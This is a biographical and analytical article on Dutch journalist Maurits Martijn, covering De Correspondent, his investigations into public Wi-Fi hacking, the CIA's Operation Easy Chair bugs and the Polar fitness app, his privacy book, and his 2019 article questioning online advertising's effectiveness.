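# Maurits Martijn: the career and main works of a Dutch technology journalist

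## From early journalism to deputy editor of De Correspondent

Maurits Martijn is a Dutch journalist who has written about data, technology and surveillance for De Correspondent, an ad-free Amsterdam news site funded by members' fees. He also served as its deputy editor. Dutch readers know him mainly for his investigations into digital data with his colleague Dimitri Tokmetzis, and for the bestseller they based on that work, *Je hebt wél iets te verbergen* ("You do have something to hide"). Readers elsewhere are more likely to know a 2019 article on whether online advertising works, which he wrote with the economics journalist Jesse Frederik.

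### A news site without advertising

De Correspondent began with a televised appeal in March 2013, when Rob Wijnberg, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper NRC Next, went on a national talk show and proposed a news site that readers would pay for. Wijnberg and his co-founders wanted 15,000 people to pay €60 each for a year's membership, and they reached that goal in eight days. The campaign brought in more than a million euros, and the site went live on 30 September 2013. Ernst-Jan Pfauth, who had run the digital side of the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, became publisher. Harald Dunnink and Sebastian Kersten, the owners of the design agency Momkai, took charge of design and technology.

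Membership grew quickly at first. About 20,000 people backed the launch, according to the site's self-description in the Online Journalism Awards' *De Correspondent* (2016). By 2016 the editors called themselves "beholden only to our 46,000 paying members", and in January 2017 Pfauth put the number at 50,000.

De Correspondent's lack of advertising matters more for Martijn's subject than for most. Companies track people online largely to sell advertisements, so a publisher that depends on advertising has a stake in the business that a reporter on surveillance investigates.

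The site also organises its writers in an unusual way. Each "correspondent" covers a theme of his or her own choosing, rather than a country or a ministry, and decides what is worth writing about within it. Around 2017 the themes included ageing, forgotten wars, the dairy industry and non-human life. The aim was to explain what lies behind the events of the last 24 hours rather than focus on the events themselves.

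Lonneke de Klerk's *De Nieuwe Journalist* (2018), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, uses in-depth interviews to examine how the journalists themselves saw this way of working. Wijnberg had broken with the ideal of objectivity and with news selected for its market value. He wanted "engaged journalism", in which writers can express their own views and readers help with the research, share their experience and criticise the result. De Klerk identified four roles in the interviews: the personal tour guide, the experimenting journalist, the discussion leader and the future-oriented journalist. In her account, journalists in these roles keep the profession's traditional values and combine them with a wish to improve things. De Klerk writes in her foreword that she already admired the site, and interviews of this kind are better evidence of what journalists want to do than of what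 they do.

### Correspondent for technology and surveillance

No source gives Martijn's education, his earlier employers or when he joined De Correspondent. The short biography on his English profile page, The Correspondent's *Maurits Martijn*, covers only his work for the Dutch site. He was writing for De Correspondent by June 2014, less than nine months after its launch, when he published an article whose title translates as "How ABN Amro knows that you need a buggy". ABN Amro is a large Dutch bank. That year, De Correspondent agreed to let Matter, a magazine on the publishing platform Medium, translate stories that might interest readers abroad. The first was Martijn's piece on the dangers of public Wi-Fi.

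The fullest description of his position at the site is in a staff list on PressThink, the blog of Jay Rosen, an American journalism professor who later campaigned for the site's English edition. *De Correspondent’s full-time writers and their beats* lists Martijn as "Technology and Surveillance Correspondent" with the motto "Exposing that which is unseen". Tokmetzis, his partner in the privacy investigations, had the related theme of the security industry. The Membership Puzzle Project, a research project on news organisations with paying members, put a second list online around March 2017. It gives Martijn the same theme and motto, although some of his colleagues' themes differ between the lists. Frederik, for example, has "Economics" in one and "Debt" in the other.

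Rosen's list also includes each writer's follower count on the site. Martijn had 15,660 followers, the third-highest among the full-time staff, but the counts mostly reflect how long writers had been there, not how popular they were. Nine of the full-time writers had between 15,000 and 16,000 followers, whatever they wrote about, and an editor's note explains that those with fewer had joined more recently. Martijn's count therefore places him among the earlier arrivals.

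His newsletter figures are more informative, since people had to sign up for it. It had 1,339 subscribers, compared with 8,215 for Rutger Bregman, the site's most popular writer. But 70.1% of Martijn's subscribers, or roughly 940 people, opened it, and 21.0% clicked on a link. Bregman's open rate was 54.3%, and only the sports writer Michiel de Hoog had a higher one than Martijn. The site had only just begun to experiment with personal newsletters and few members knew about them, so Martijn's subscribers were probably among his keenest readers, and the percentages shouldn't be taken to represent the membership as a whole.

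### The English edition

De Correspondent had been translating some of its articles since 2015. At the end of 2018, its founders raised $2.6 million from the public for an English-language sister site, The Correspondent. They had prepared for the campaign with $1.8 million in grants and loans from the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and a Dutch media foundation. Well-known Americans such as the statistician Nate Silver endorsed the campaign.

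Many backers believed they were paying for an American newsroom, but in March 2019 the founders announced that they would stay in Amsterdam. Zainab Shah, their first employee in the United States, said she felt betrayed. At the end of April the organisation apologised for "screwing up" the launch and offered refunds.

The newsroom that opened on 30 September 2019 had five full-time journalists, in Minnesota, Italy, Nigeria, India and London, according to Laura Hazard Owen in Nieman Lab's *After a $2.6M crowdfunding campaign...* (2019). Wijnberg planned to add freelancers and to translate work by the Dutch correspondents that would make sense to readers in other countries. Martijn was not one of the five; he wrote for the new site from the Dutch newsroom.

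His main contribution was the advertising article he wrote with Frederik, which appeared in 2019, within three months of the launch. People who work on technology policy read it. *De prijs van een surveillancesamenleving* (2021), an essay from the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology, cites it in a footnote alongside a study of advertising experiments at Facebook. The essay discusses whether surveillance technology is a danger, an opportunity or a hype, and connects this question to artificial intelligence, where sceptics argue that many kinds of AI systems have not been shown to work.

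The Correspondent closed on 31 December 2020. Its managers had expected to spend $3.2 million up to the end of September 2020 and to receive $555,000 from new members in that time, Nieman Lab reported. Even with the $2.6 million from the campaign, this income would fall slightly short of the costs, so a second year depended on the founding members paying again. Only 27% of them renewed for 2021. Pfauth and Wijnberg also blamed the pandemic, when readers wanted the immediate news that the site had promised not to provide.

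### Deputy editor

Martijn probably became deputy editor of De Correspondent between about 2017 and 2020. Staff lists from around 2017 give his theme but no editorial post. His profile at The Correspondent, which stopped publishing at the end of 2020, describes him as "deputy editor at De Correspondent", still writing about data and technology. His motto had also changed, from exposing the unseen to "Make journalism indispensable".

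The profile cannot be relied on for Martijn's current position. On 24 February 2026, twelve and a half years after its launch, De Correspondent announced that it would get a new editor-in-chief and two new deputies because its whole editorial leadership was stepping down to have more time to write. The outgoing leadership consisted of an editor-in-chief and two deputies, and three people signed the announcement: Wijnberg, Rosan Smits and Maaike Goslinga. Martijn was not among them, so he must have given up the deputy editorship earlier. It is unclear when he did so and which post he holds now.

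## Investigations and a book on privacy with Dimitri Tokmetzis

Martijn did much of his work on digital data with Dimitri Tokmetzis, who had already written a book on digital profiles, *De digitale schaduw* ("The digital shadow", 2012). Tokmetzis wrote for De Correspondent until at least 2018 and now leads the data team at Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative news site, according to the European Press Prize.

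Martijn also worked without Tokmetzis. He wrote his 2014 article on public Wi-Fi alone. He worked on Operation Armchair, the story that won him two awards in 2016, with Cees Wiebes, who has written several books on spy agencies.

### What a hacker saw in Amsterdam cafés

For the Wi-Fi article, Martijn wanted to know what a stranger could learn about people who go online in a café. He visited three cafés in Amsterdam with Wouter Slotboom, an "ethical hacker" who advises people and companies on security by showing them how easily he can do damage. Slotboom carried a device slightly larger than a pack of cigarettes and hid it under a menu. Soon, 20 phones and laptops had connected to it.

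For convenience, most phones and laptops look for networks they have used before and join them automatically. The names of those networks showed that one customer had been online at Heathrow airport and was probably staying at a particular Amsterdam hostel. Slotboom's device could also pose as a familiar network. Martijn saw fake versions of his home and office networks appear on his phone, which automatically connected to one of them. Slotboom could then watch the traffic. Even phones that weren't in use sent plenty of it, because mail programs and apps contact their servers all the time.

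In the second café the two men could see which websites people were visiting and that one man had a gay dating app on his phone. An app was sending someone's location to an online advertising company. None of the devices they sampled had the latest version of its operating system, so each had known security holes.

The most striking case was a woman sitting ten feet away. In less than 20 minutes they learned where she was born, where she had studied, that she was interested in yoga and that she had been reading advice on how to save a relationship. The Wi-Fi had mainly given them her name and the fact that she used Delicious, a site where people share bookmarks. Using these, they found most of the other details in her public bookmarks and through Google.

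In the third café Martijn, who had agreed to be the target, asked what Slotboom would do to harm him. Within 20 minutes Slotboom had captured his login details for email, Facebook, his bank and DigiD, the account that Dutch people use for government services. He did this partly by sending Martijn to a copy of his bank's website. The English text at The Correspondent does not mention any permission from the other customers, although Martijn changed their names and he and Slotboom erased the data afterwards.

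The article is good evidence of what hackers could do over public Wi-Fi in 2014, but poor evidence of how often they did it. Martijn cites one estimate that 822 million records were exposed worldwide in 2013 and another that 37.3 million people were targets of attempts to steal payment details, but neither figure measures theft over public Wi-Fi. Smithsonian Magazine's *All the Things a Hacker Can Find Out About You*, which summarised the story for American readers, pointed out that most coffee shops have no hackers in them.

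The English version, "Here's Why Public Wifi is a Public Health Hazard", was among the most recommended stories in late 2014 on the page of Matter, the magazine that had requested the translation. Martijn also asked experts how to use public networks safely. The Correspondent's *How to safely use a public Wi-Fi network* begins with the advice not to use them at all if you want absolute security.

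That advice is now dated, because web encryption has become more common. In 2014 many websites still sent their pages unencrypted, so Slotboom could read them and even replace words and pictures on other people's screens. Most sites now use https, an encrypted connection, so whoever controls the network can usually see which site a person opens but not what they read or type there. The browser also checks the site's identity, which makes it harder to pass off a copied bank page as the real one.

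Public Wi-Fi still carries some risk. SIDN's *Many Dutch people are still using (insecure) public Wi-Fi* recommends using a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption, and deleting public networks from devices, because criminals can imitate them. De Ruiter, a product manager at SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, warns in *What you need to know about the security of public wifi* that a network password is not enough protection either.

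### Operation Armchair

Operation Armchair (*Operatie Leunstoel* in Dutch) is about an older kind of eavesdropping. It began with a message from a school friend whom Martijn had not seen for about ten years. After their father's death, the friend and his brother had found a lighter engraved with an armchair, along with three typed pages by Gerhard Prins, a former colleague of their grandfather. Prins wrote that the small radar laboratory where the two men had worked, in the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk, had secretly built listening devices for the CIA.

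In September 1952 a technician found a bug in the US ambassador's residence in Moscow, inside a wooden carving that Soviet children had presented as a gift in 1945. The bug had no battery and stayed off until someone aimed radio waves at it from outside, so it was almost impossible to detect and could last almost indefinitely. The Americans wanted a similar device, and according to Prins, the CIA turned to Noordwijk for help, under the code name Easy Chair.

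Martijn and Wiebes had only one source, who had died. Two of the colleagues Prins named had also died, and another would talk only if the intelligence services opened their files. Martijn and Wiebes therefore asked the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, for its documents. It refused, citing national security and relations with the United States. They appealed, and at a hearing they argued that the service's own historian had already described its work with the CIA in that period. Five months later they received 50 pages.

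At least nine of those pages confirmed the most spectacular claim in Prins's notes. In November 1958 the BVD, the predecessor of the AIVD, learned that the Soviet embassy in The Hague had ordered furniture, and it hid one of the Noordwijk bugs in a desk before delivery. The daughter of the laboratory's founder gave a matching account, based on stories her father had told at dinner. Martijn and Wiebes then spoke by phone to Thijs Hoekstra, aged 95, whom they had presumed dead. He told them that he had planted bugs for the laboratory and had sat with a CIA officer under the canvas of a truck parked outside the embassy when the ambassador's laugh came through. The Correspondent published the full story in English.

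The Dutch article appeared on 24 September 2015, and specialists have checked what it added to the historical record. Until then the only published clue to a Dutch role was one paragraph in a 1992 book by the American writer David Wise, which mentioned an unnamed laboratory in the Netherlands. *EASYCHAIR*, a history by Crypto Museum, a Dutch online museum of spy equipment, acknowledges that the article identified the laboratory. For Wiebes the larger point was that the Americans had come to the Dutch for technology, whereas historians had seen the Dutch services as junior partners dependent on American money and knowledge.

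The museum also corrects the article's date for the CIA's approach to the laboratory. Martijn and Wiebes concluded from the BVD files that it happened in 1952 and that Prins was wrong to say 1954, but the museum agrees with Prins, based on documents it holds. Both dates may have some basis, since the museum accepts that the CIA contacted the BVD in late 1952 and that the BVD tried the electronics company Philips before the laboratory.

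The article also wrongly describes the Dutch bug as "microphone-free", like the Soviet one. The laboratory could not make a reliable copy in 1955 and built a different device, with transistors and a microphone, that drew its power from the radio beam. Neither correction undermines the article's main finding.

Accounts differ on how useful the bug was. A former BVD officer told Martijn and Wiebes that the devices didn't work very well and that the service had dropped them by the early 1960s. Prins remembered about six months of good results, after which the Soviets apparently built a soundproof room and the bug picked up only the ambassador's German lessons. Crypto Museum's *Operation Easy Chair* accepts his version and calls the operation a success. The CIA was satisfied enough to keep buying from the Noordwijk laboratory until it closed in 1994. Martijn never found out what his friend's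 grandfather had known, the question the family had started with.

In 2016 the story won De Loep, which VVOJ's *Juryrapport de Loep 2025* (2026) defines as the prize for the best investigative journalism in the Netherlands and Flanders. It also won the VOJN award for best investigative journalism. No source gives the juries' reasons. Martijn's profile at The Correspondent mentions, but does not name, several other prizes he shared with Tokmetzis for research into digital data. According to Crypto Museum, Wiebes later wrote a book that retells the embassy operation in detail.

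### The Polar fitness app

In January 2018 Nathan Ruser discovered that maps published by the fitness app Strava revealed military outposts, because soldiers recorded their runs there. Six months later De Correspondent and Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available information, showed that a rival app from Polar, a maker of heart-rate monitors, made it possible to identify individual soldiers at a base. Polar let its users share their exercise on a public map.

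Polar put every exercise a user had recorded since 2014 on one map, while other apps showed each exercise separately and often limited how many a stranger could see. Anyone could look up a military base, pick a run that someone had recorded there and see where else that person exercised. People tend to switch their tracker on when they leave the house and off when they return, so the start and end points clustered around their homes. Many users had also given their full names.

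The researchers collected data on nearly 6,500 users who had exercised at more than 200 sensitive sites. These users had recorded over 650,000 exercises, or about 100 each, which is plenty to identify a home address. Bellingcat's *After Strava, Polar is Revealing the Homes of Soldiers and Spies* (2018) describes a high-ranking officer at an airbase known to host nuclear weapons, who jogged on the base and, on Sunday mornings, from a house nearby. In another case, the researchers used the altitude recorded by the tracker to work out which floor of an apartment building someone lived on.

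The figure of 6,500 counts everyone who recorded exercise at the chosen sites, whether or not they were confirmed to be soldiers or spies. Bellingcat doesn't say how many people's names and homes it had established, and GPS errors and large apartment buildings made some addresses uncertain. The problem clearly extended beyond one army, since the people Bellingcat identified included staff of the FBI and the NSA, submarine crews, troops near the North Korean border and Russian soldiers in Crimea.

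Polar suspended the map and began working on a way for users to delete their whole history at once. It said that the public data came from users who had opted in to sharing, but private settings had become the default only in August 2017, and only for new accounts. If a user later chose the strictest setting, their old exercises stayed visible. Even runs marked as private could be traced to one person, because the user's identification number was easy to retrieve.

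The US military had reviewed its rules on fitness trackers by then, but the researchers could still identify many Americans. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred personnel from using location features on phones and trackers in operational areas.

Martijn's part in the investigation is uncertain. Foeke Postma, a researcher at the Dutch peace organisation PAX, wrote the Bellingcat report. *Dimitri Tokmetzis*, a page from NIAS, the research institute where Tokmetzis has been journalist in residence, lists the De Correspondent article among Tokmetzis's publications. Neither the report nor the NIAS page connects Martijn with the Polar story, and the NIAS page mentions him only as co-author of the 2016 book.

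The problem continued after Polar's map was gone. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter in 2025 tracked more than 1,400 workouts that seven bodyguards of Sweden's royal family and prime minister had uploaded to Strava. Tokmetzis returned to the subject at Follow the Money with an investigation of soldiers who use the dating app Tinder. The investigation was shortlisted for the European Press Prize in 2026.

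### *Je hebt wél iets te verbergen*

Martijn and Tokmetzis published their book in 2016, after several years of reporting on privacy and surveillance. Its title contradicts the familiar argument that people who do nothing wrong lose nothing by being watched. For the book, the two journalists learned to hack computers and break into smartphones, questioned senior officials and data traders, and interviewed thinkers on surveillance. They call privacy the most threatened human right of our time.

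The publisher's description of the new edition opens with an ordinary visit to someone's home. Facebook knows whom you visited, the tax authority saw how you travelled, Apple recorded how long you stayed, Amazon heard what you said, and Google already knew that you were planning to go. Nobody in the example has done anything wrong. It is meant to show that people give away far more information, to more organisations, than they realise, and so can't judge whether they have anything to hide. Martijn and Tokmetzis then turn to the consequences, which they describe as far-reaching for everyone.

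Tokmetzis's earlier book, *De digitale schaduw*, gives the clearest answer to anyone who accepts every item on that list but still believes the nothing-to-hide argument and asks where the harm is. Organisations use personal data to build risk and customer profiles, grouping each person with others who resemble them. They use these categories to help decide how closely to watch someone, whether to offer them insurance and on what terms, and whether to give them a mortgage. Tokmetzis argues that people stand to lose freedom of choice and equal chances in life as well as privacy.

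This reply is strong because it challenges an assumption that usually goes unnoticed. "I have nothing to hide" makes sense if the watcher judges you by what you have done. But profiling also relies on what people like you have done, and a clean record doesn't protect you from that.

The investigations suggest another answer, that whether information is harmless depends on who has it. A soldier has no reason to hide a Sunday run from friends, but good reason to hide a home address from an enemy. The woman in the café had chosen to make her bookmarks public, though presumably not so that a journalist at the next table could work out that her relationship was in trouble. These cases lack victims, however. Slotboom attacked a volunteer, and Bellingcat warned of what extremists or foreign intelligence services could do with Polar's data but did not report that any had done it. The cases show that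 the exposure was real, but not how often it leads to harm.

Security officials would probably object that the state needs some of this data to protect people, but there is no such objection to the book, or critical review of it, in any of the sources. The publisher quotes only praise, from the technology entrepreneur Alexander Klöpping and from Huib Modderkolk, a journalist who covers intelligence services.

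After the Tinder investigation, Tokmetzis took up the general question in an opinion piece, *Tinderende militairen tonen nogmaals aan* (2024), whose headline says that privacy is not the enemy of security. He has a good case for soldiers, since the data that exposes them also endangers the country they defend. The same reasoning less obviously covers an intelligence service that wants to monitor a particular suspect, because privacy and security can conflict there. Martijn recognises this in Operation Armchair, where he writes that secret services have "excellent reasons" for secrecy, even as he fights one of them for its files.

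The new edition kept the subtitle, *Over het levensbelang van privacy* ("On the vital importance of privacy"), and is also available as an audiobook. Any other changes are undocumented. Tokmetzis's next book project, on satellites, starts from a gloomier position than he and Martijn took in 2016. Its description at NIAS refers to "a world where privacy is impossible" and raises the question of who benefits from seeing everything.

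The argument about profiles also raises the factual question of how well they work. An inaccurate profile can still do harm, for instance if it leads a bank to turn down a reliable borrower. But the claim that companies can predict and steer what people do is much stronger, and in 2019 Martijn helped cast doubt on it in online advertising, the business that collects the most data.

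## The 2019 article on online advertising with Jesse Frederik

In "The new dot com bubble is here: it's called online advertising" (2019), Martijn and his colleague Jesse Frederik argue that most companies have little idea whether their online advertisements make anyone buy anything. The piece first appeared in Dutch, and Alana Gillespie translated it for The Correspondent.

According to a closing note, the two men worked on the article together, but Frederik tells the story. He is therefore the "I" who interviews economists and admits to having once thought of the big technology companies as "all-knowing entities". No source shows how he and Martijn divided the research.

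The economists had worked for companies such as Yahoo, Google, Microsoft, eBay and Facebook, and several had run advertising experiments there. Their results conflicted with popular fears of "the end of free will", as the historian Yuval Noah Harari put it, or the loss of "the will to will", in the words of Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard. Frederik and Martijn argue that advertisements change what people buy, but much less than the companies paying for them think.

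### Customers who would have come anyway

In the article, an imaginary restaurant called Luigi's Pizzeria pays three teenagers to hand out coupons. Far more customers use coupons from one of them than from the other two, because he stands in the pizzeria's waiting area and gives them to people who were about to order a pizza anyway.

Economists call sales that would have happened without the coupon a selection effect. The advertising effect includes only the sales the coupon caused. Luigi can count the coupons that come back, but he can't work out from that total how many extra pizzas he sold.

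Online advertising has a worse version of the same problem, because platforms are designed to find people who are likely to click or buy. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, describe a jewellery campaign that initially targets both men and women. Women turn out to buy more often, so the platform soon shows them more of the ads. If the jeweller then compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't, it is largely comparing women with men.

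Some selection happens even without targeting, because people have to be online to see an online ad, and people who spend more time online also do more of their shopping there. Someone trekking in Nepal sees no ads and buys nothing, but not because they saw no ads.

### The eBay experiments

Steve Tadelis, an economist at Berkeley, began a year at eBay in August 2011. The company's marketing consultants told him that its best advertising was brand keyword advertising, in which eBay paid search engines to show a link to its site when someone searched for "eBay". They calculated that every dollar spent this way earned at least $12.28. By that estimate, a budget of about $20 million a year earned at least $245.6 million.

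Tadelis didn't believe the ads were bringing eBay extra visitors. He reasoned that anyone who types "eBay" into a search engine already wants to go to eBay, and a free link to the site usually appeared right below the paid one. The consultants grumbled when he proposed switching the ads off to see what happened.

He got his test a few months later, when eBay stopped buying ads for its own name on Bing and Yahoo to pressure them in a dispute over prices. After three months, all the traffic that had come through the paid links was coming through the free ones.

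eBay then let Tadelis stop all its Google ads in a third of the United States, including ads for ordinary words such as "shoes" and "glassware". The marketing department expected sales to fall by at least 5%, but they hardly changed. Tadelis calculated that eBay had been losing about 63 cents on every dollar it spent on search advertising.

The experiment is good evidence that the ads lost money, but that figure is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $1.24 to a loss of 3 cents per dollar spent. A loss of more than a dollar would mean that the ads drove customers away, which is hard to believe, so the larger losses in that range mostly reflect random variation in sales.

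*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, supports the article's account. They found that brand keyword ads had no measurable short-term benefit. Ads for other keywords did influence new and infrequent users, but most of the spending went on ads clicked by regular customers, who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative.

Nearly everyone in the United States had heard of eBay by 2012, which limits what other companies can learn from its experience. A small shop that nobody searches for by name has fewer regular customers to waste advertising money on, and it can't count on a free link near the top of the search results.

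### The Facebook experiments

In an experiment, a platform randomly splits the target audience in two before the campaign starts and withholds the ad from one half, the control group, so that the groups differ only in whether they can see it. When the ad would have appeared to someone in the control group, Facebook instead shows the ad that came second in its auction.

The article's main Facebook example is a large retailer. By the usual calculation, the retailer had to show its ad 1,490 times to get one buyer. An experiment raised that estimate to 14,300, because most of the buyers would have shopped there anyway.

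These numbers match one of 15 experiments in the expanded paper by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018). Of the people who saw the retailer's ad, 0.284% bought something, compared with 0.217% of those who could have seen it but didn't. The gap of 0.067 percentage points is about one person in 1,490. By comparing the two randomly assigned groups, the researchers estimated the ad's real effect at 0.007 percentage points, or about one person in 14,300.

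The article gets some details wrong. It counts showings of the ad, whereas the paper counts people, and each person reached saw the ad about ten times on average. The researchers also multiplied all the purchase rates by a secret random number to protect the advertisers, so 1,490 and 14,300 are not real rates and only the ratio between them is meaningful.

The ad caused about one purchase in 40, since 0.007 is roughly a fortieth of 0.284. The ratio of one in ten is the ad's share of the gap in purchases between people who saw it and people who didn't. It is higher than the ad's share of all purchases because people who hadn't seen the ad were buying things too.

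Even the ratio is uncertain, because the ad's estimated 2.7% increase in purchases has a 95% interval from −0.3% to 6%. The ad would explain about a quarter of the gap at the top of that range and none of it at the bottom.

Frederik and Martijn write that in seven of the 15 experiments the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2018 paper gives a slightly different count, with 14 experiments measuring purchases and six of those finding no statistically significant effect. Frederik and Martijn say little about the other eight, although some of those campaigns clearly worked. The table compares the increase in purchases that the experiment found with the apparent increase from simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't.

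| Advertiser | Apparent increase | Increase in the experiment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer in the article | 131% | 2.7% (−0.3% to 6%) |
| Online shop A | 4,074% | 2.4% (−0.1% to 5%) |
| Online shop B | 365% | 62% (43% to 86%) |
| Another retailer | 316% | 73% (49% to 103%) |
| Online shop C | 678% | 450% (306% to 761%) |

The simple comparison exaggerates in every row, as the article claims, but the amount varies widely. From the middle column alone, an advertiser couldn't tell that online shop C's campaign was excellent and online shop A's may have been useless.

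The 15 experiments were not a representative sample, and the researchers left out retargeting, which means showing people ads for products they have already looked at. The article's example of a dress that follows a shopper around the internet is retargeting, so these experiments can't show whether that kind of ad works.

### Why a million people are not enough

Google's Eric Schmidt once told a television executive that an advertiser who spends X dollars on Google knows it will get Y dollars in revenue. Randall Lewis, who later worked at Google, tried to measure such returns in 25 large experiments at Yahoo but mostly couldn't.

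The article compares measuring the effect of advertising to estimating how many people have a rare disease. A survey of 10,000 people gives a good estimate of how many had flu, but a poor one of how many have cystic fibrosis. Rarity is only part of the problem, because customers also differ enormously in how much they spend.

In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) work through a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person, which yields 17.5 cents in gross profit. Sales over the period average $7 per person, but purchases are infrequent and large, so the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, is $75.

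With N people in each group, the typical random error in the difference between the groups is 75 × √(2/N) dollars. With a million people per group, that is about 11 cents, so the retailer can be fairly sure that a 35-cent effect is not zero. But the 95% margin is about 21 cents either way, which is large compared with the 14 cents the campaign cost. A campaign that really returned 25% could easily appear to have lost half its money or doubled it. With only 100,000 people per group, the retailer would fail to detect any effect about three times out of four.

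The results of the real experiments were about as uncertain as those in this example. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a summary on a World Bank blog, only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50%.

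This is the article's best evidence that advertisers don't know what they are getting for their money, but it doesn't show that they are getting nothing. The campaign in Lewis and Rao's example is a success, yet its effect is almost invisible in the sales figures. An effect can be tiny compared with the random variation in sales and still be large compared with the price of an ad. If returns are nearly impossible to measure, critics of advertising can't measure them either, but Martijn and Frederik sometimes move from claiming that nobody knows whether advertising works to claiming that it barely works.

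### Who wants to know

Martijn and Frederik also argue that many marketers would rather not find out whether their ads work. Justin Rao, Lewis's co-author, was at Microsoft when the eBay results made the news, and could see how advertisers on its search engine Bing responded. Brand keyword advertising fell by only 10%. Some companies stopped their ads for a while, and the data showed that the ads had been pointless, but the companies started buying them again.

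Frederik and Martijn attribute this to incentives. A company wants to know whether its ads make money, but its marketing department wants a bigger budget, and flattering numbers help it get one. David Reiley, who used to run Yahoo's economics team, said that "bad methodology makes everyone happy." When Tadelis planned to test another kind of advertising at eBay, the manager in charge warned that he wouldn't believe a bad result.

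These stories are plausible, but they all come from economists, some of whom had spent years trying to persuade companies to run experiments. The consultants and marketing managers appear only in the economists' anecdotes.

Firms may also have more innocent reasons for not running experiments. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) told an audience at the US Federal Trade Commission that many firms avoid them because the platforms have technical limits, experiments seem expensive, and firms believe other methods work well enough. Using a control group also means not advertising to some people who might have bought something. And if even a large experiment leaves the return uncertain by 100 percentage points, a manager who skips it isn't necessarily avoiding the truth.

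*Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, a survey of firms that advertise on Facebook, found that few ran experiments and that the ones that did performed better. This comparison has its own selection problem, since well-run companies may be more likely to experiment.

### Later experiments

Much larger collections of experiments show better what a typical campaign achieves. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments run on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median increase from the ads was 29% for page visits, 18% for additions to a shopping cart and 5% for purchases. In an earlier set of 432 experiments with display ads on Google's network, which Gordon and colleagues cite in their 2018 paper, the median increase in purchases was 8%.

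The typical effect on sales is small but not zero. Whether a 5% increase is worth paying for depends on the price of the ads and the profit on each sale, which these medians don't measure. The advertisers in the Facebook set had all chosen to run experiments, and others may do worse.

The newer study strongly supports the article on measurement. Moakler works at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. When they estimated the effect of the ads without using the control groups, their two methods put the median increase in purchases at 24% and 64%, when the true figure was 5%. The methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. This fits Martijn and Frederik's suspicion about the dress ad that follows you around, because selection is likely to be strongest among such people.

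None of this settles what the personal data are worth. Frederik and Martijn wrote that nobody knew "whether all this privacy violation works as advertised". The economists Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman, Bradley Shapiro and Robert Moakler have since partly answered that question in an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimated that the median cost of winning one extra customer would rise by about a third if Facebook could no longer use data about people's behaviour on other websites and apps to decide who sees an ad.

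Tracking therefore helps advertisers reach people whom an ad can persuade, and the article was too sceptical about that. This also gives companies a sound commercial reason to continue the data collection that Martijn and Tokmetzis object to in their privacy book. But a saving of this size is far from evidence that advertisers can hack people's brains.

### Whether it was a bubble

Marketers who replied to the article accepted much of its evidence. Nigel Hollis, in *Why online advertising is like a $273 billion-dollar cult*, called it "undoubtedly right" that companies waste much of their digital spending, and agreed that too many of them don't want to hear it. *Digital advertising is not the dot com bubble, improper attribution is* (2019), a post on a marketing blog, argued that the problem is attribution, the practice of deciding which ad gets the credit for a sale, rather than advertising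 itself. That is probably more accurate, since the eBay and Facebook experiments are clearer evidence of bad attribution than of bad ads.

Others took the word "bubble" more seriously. Search Engine Journal's *Digital Advertising Is Not the Next Internet Bubble* rejected it. *Advertising Is A Bubble* (2020) accepted it, because advertising made up 97% of Facebook's sales and 88% of sales at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and both companies' enormous stock market value depended on the belief that targeting pays for itself.

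Rita McGrath, who writes about business strategy, explains that a bubble can form when inflated beliefs about future value conflict with the actual value. The article makes a good case that beliefs about online advertising are inflated. But a bubble also has to burst, which requires buyers to change their minds, and the article's own evidence from Bing suggests that they don't.

It is also unclear where else advertisers would spend the money, since television advertising has a poor record too. *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, discusses a University of Chicago study of 288 brands, at least 11.2% of which had a clearly positive long-term return. AdExchanger adds that ads may have benefits the study didn't measure, such as making customers less sensitive to price.

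The collapse that the article's title forecast hasn't happened. In 2018, according to the article, advertisers spent $273 billion online worldwide, of which $116 billion went to Google and $54.5 billion to Facebook. By 2025, Google's annual advertising revenue was nearly $300 billion and Meta's was nearly $200 billion, according to the companies' own results. But this growth doesn't prove that the ads work, because companies that credit their ads with sales they would have made anyway will keep buying more of them. *The High Cost Of Bad Measurement*, an undated column in the same trade publication, AdExchanger, says that most advertisers still use methods that overstate their results.
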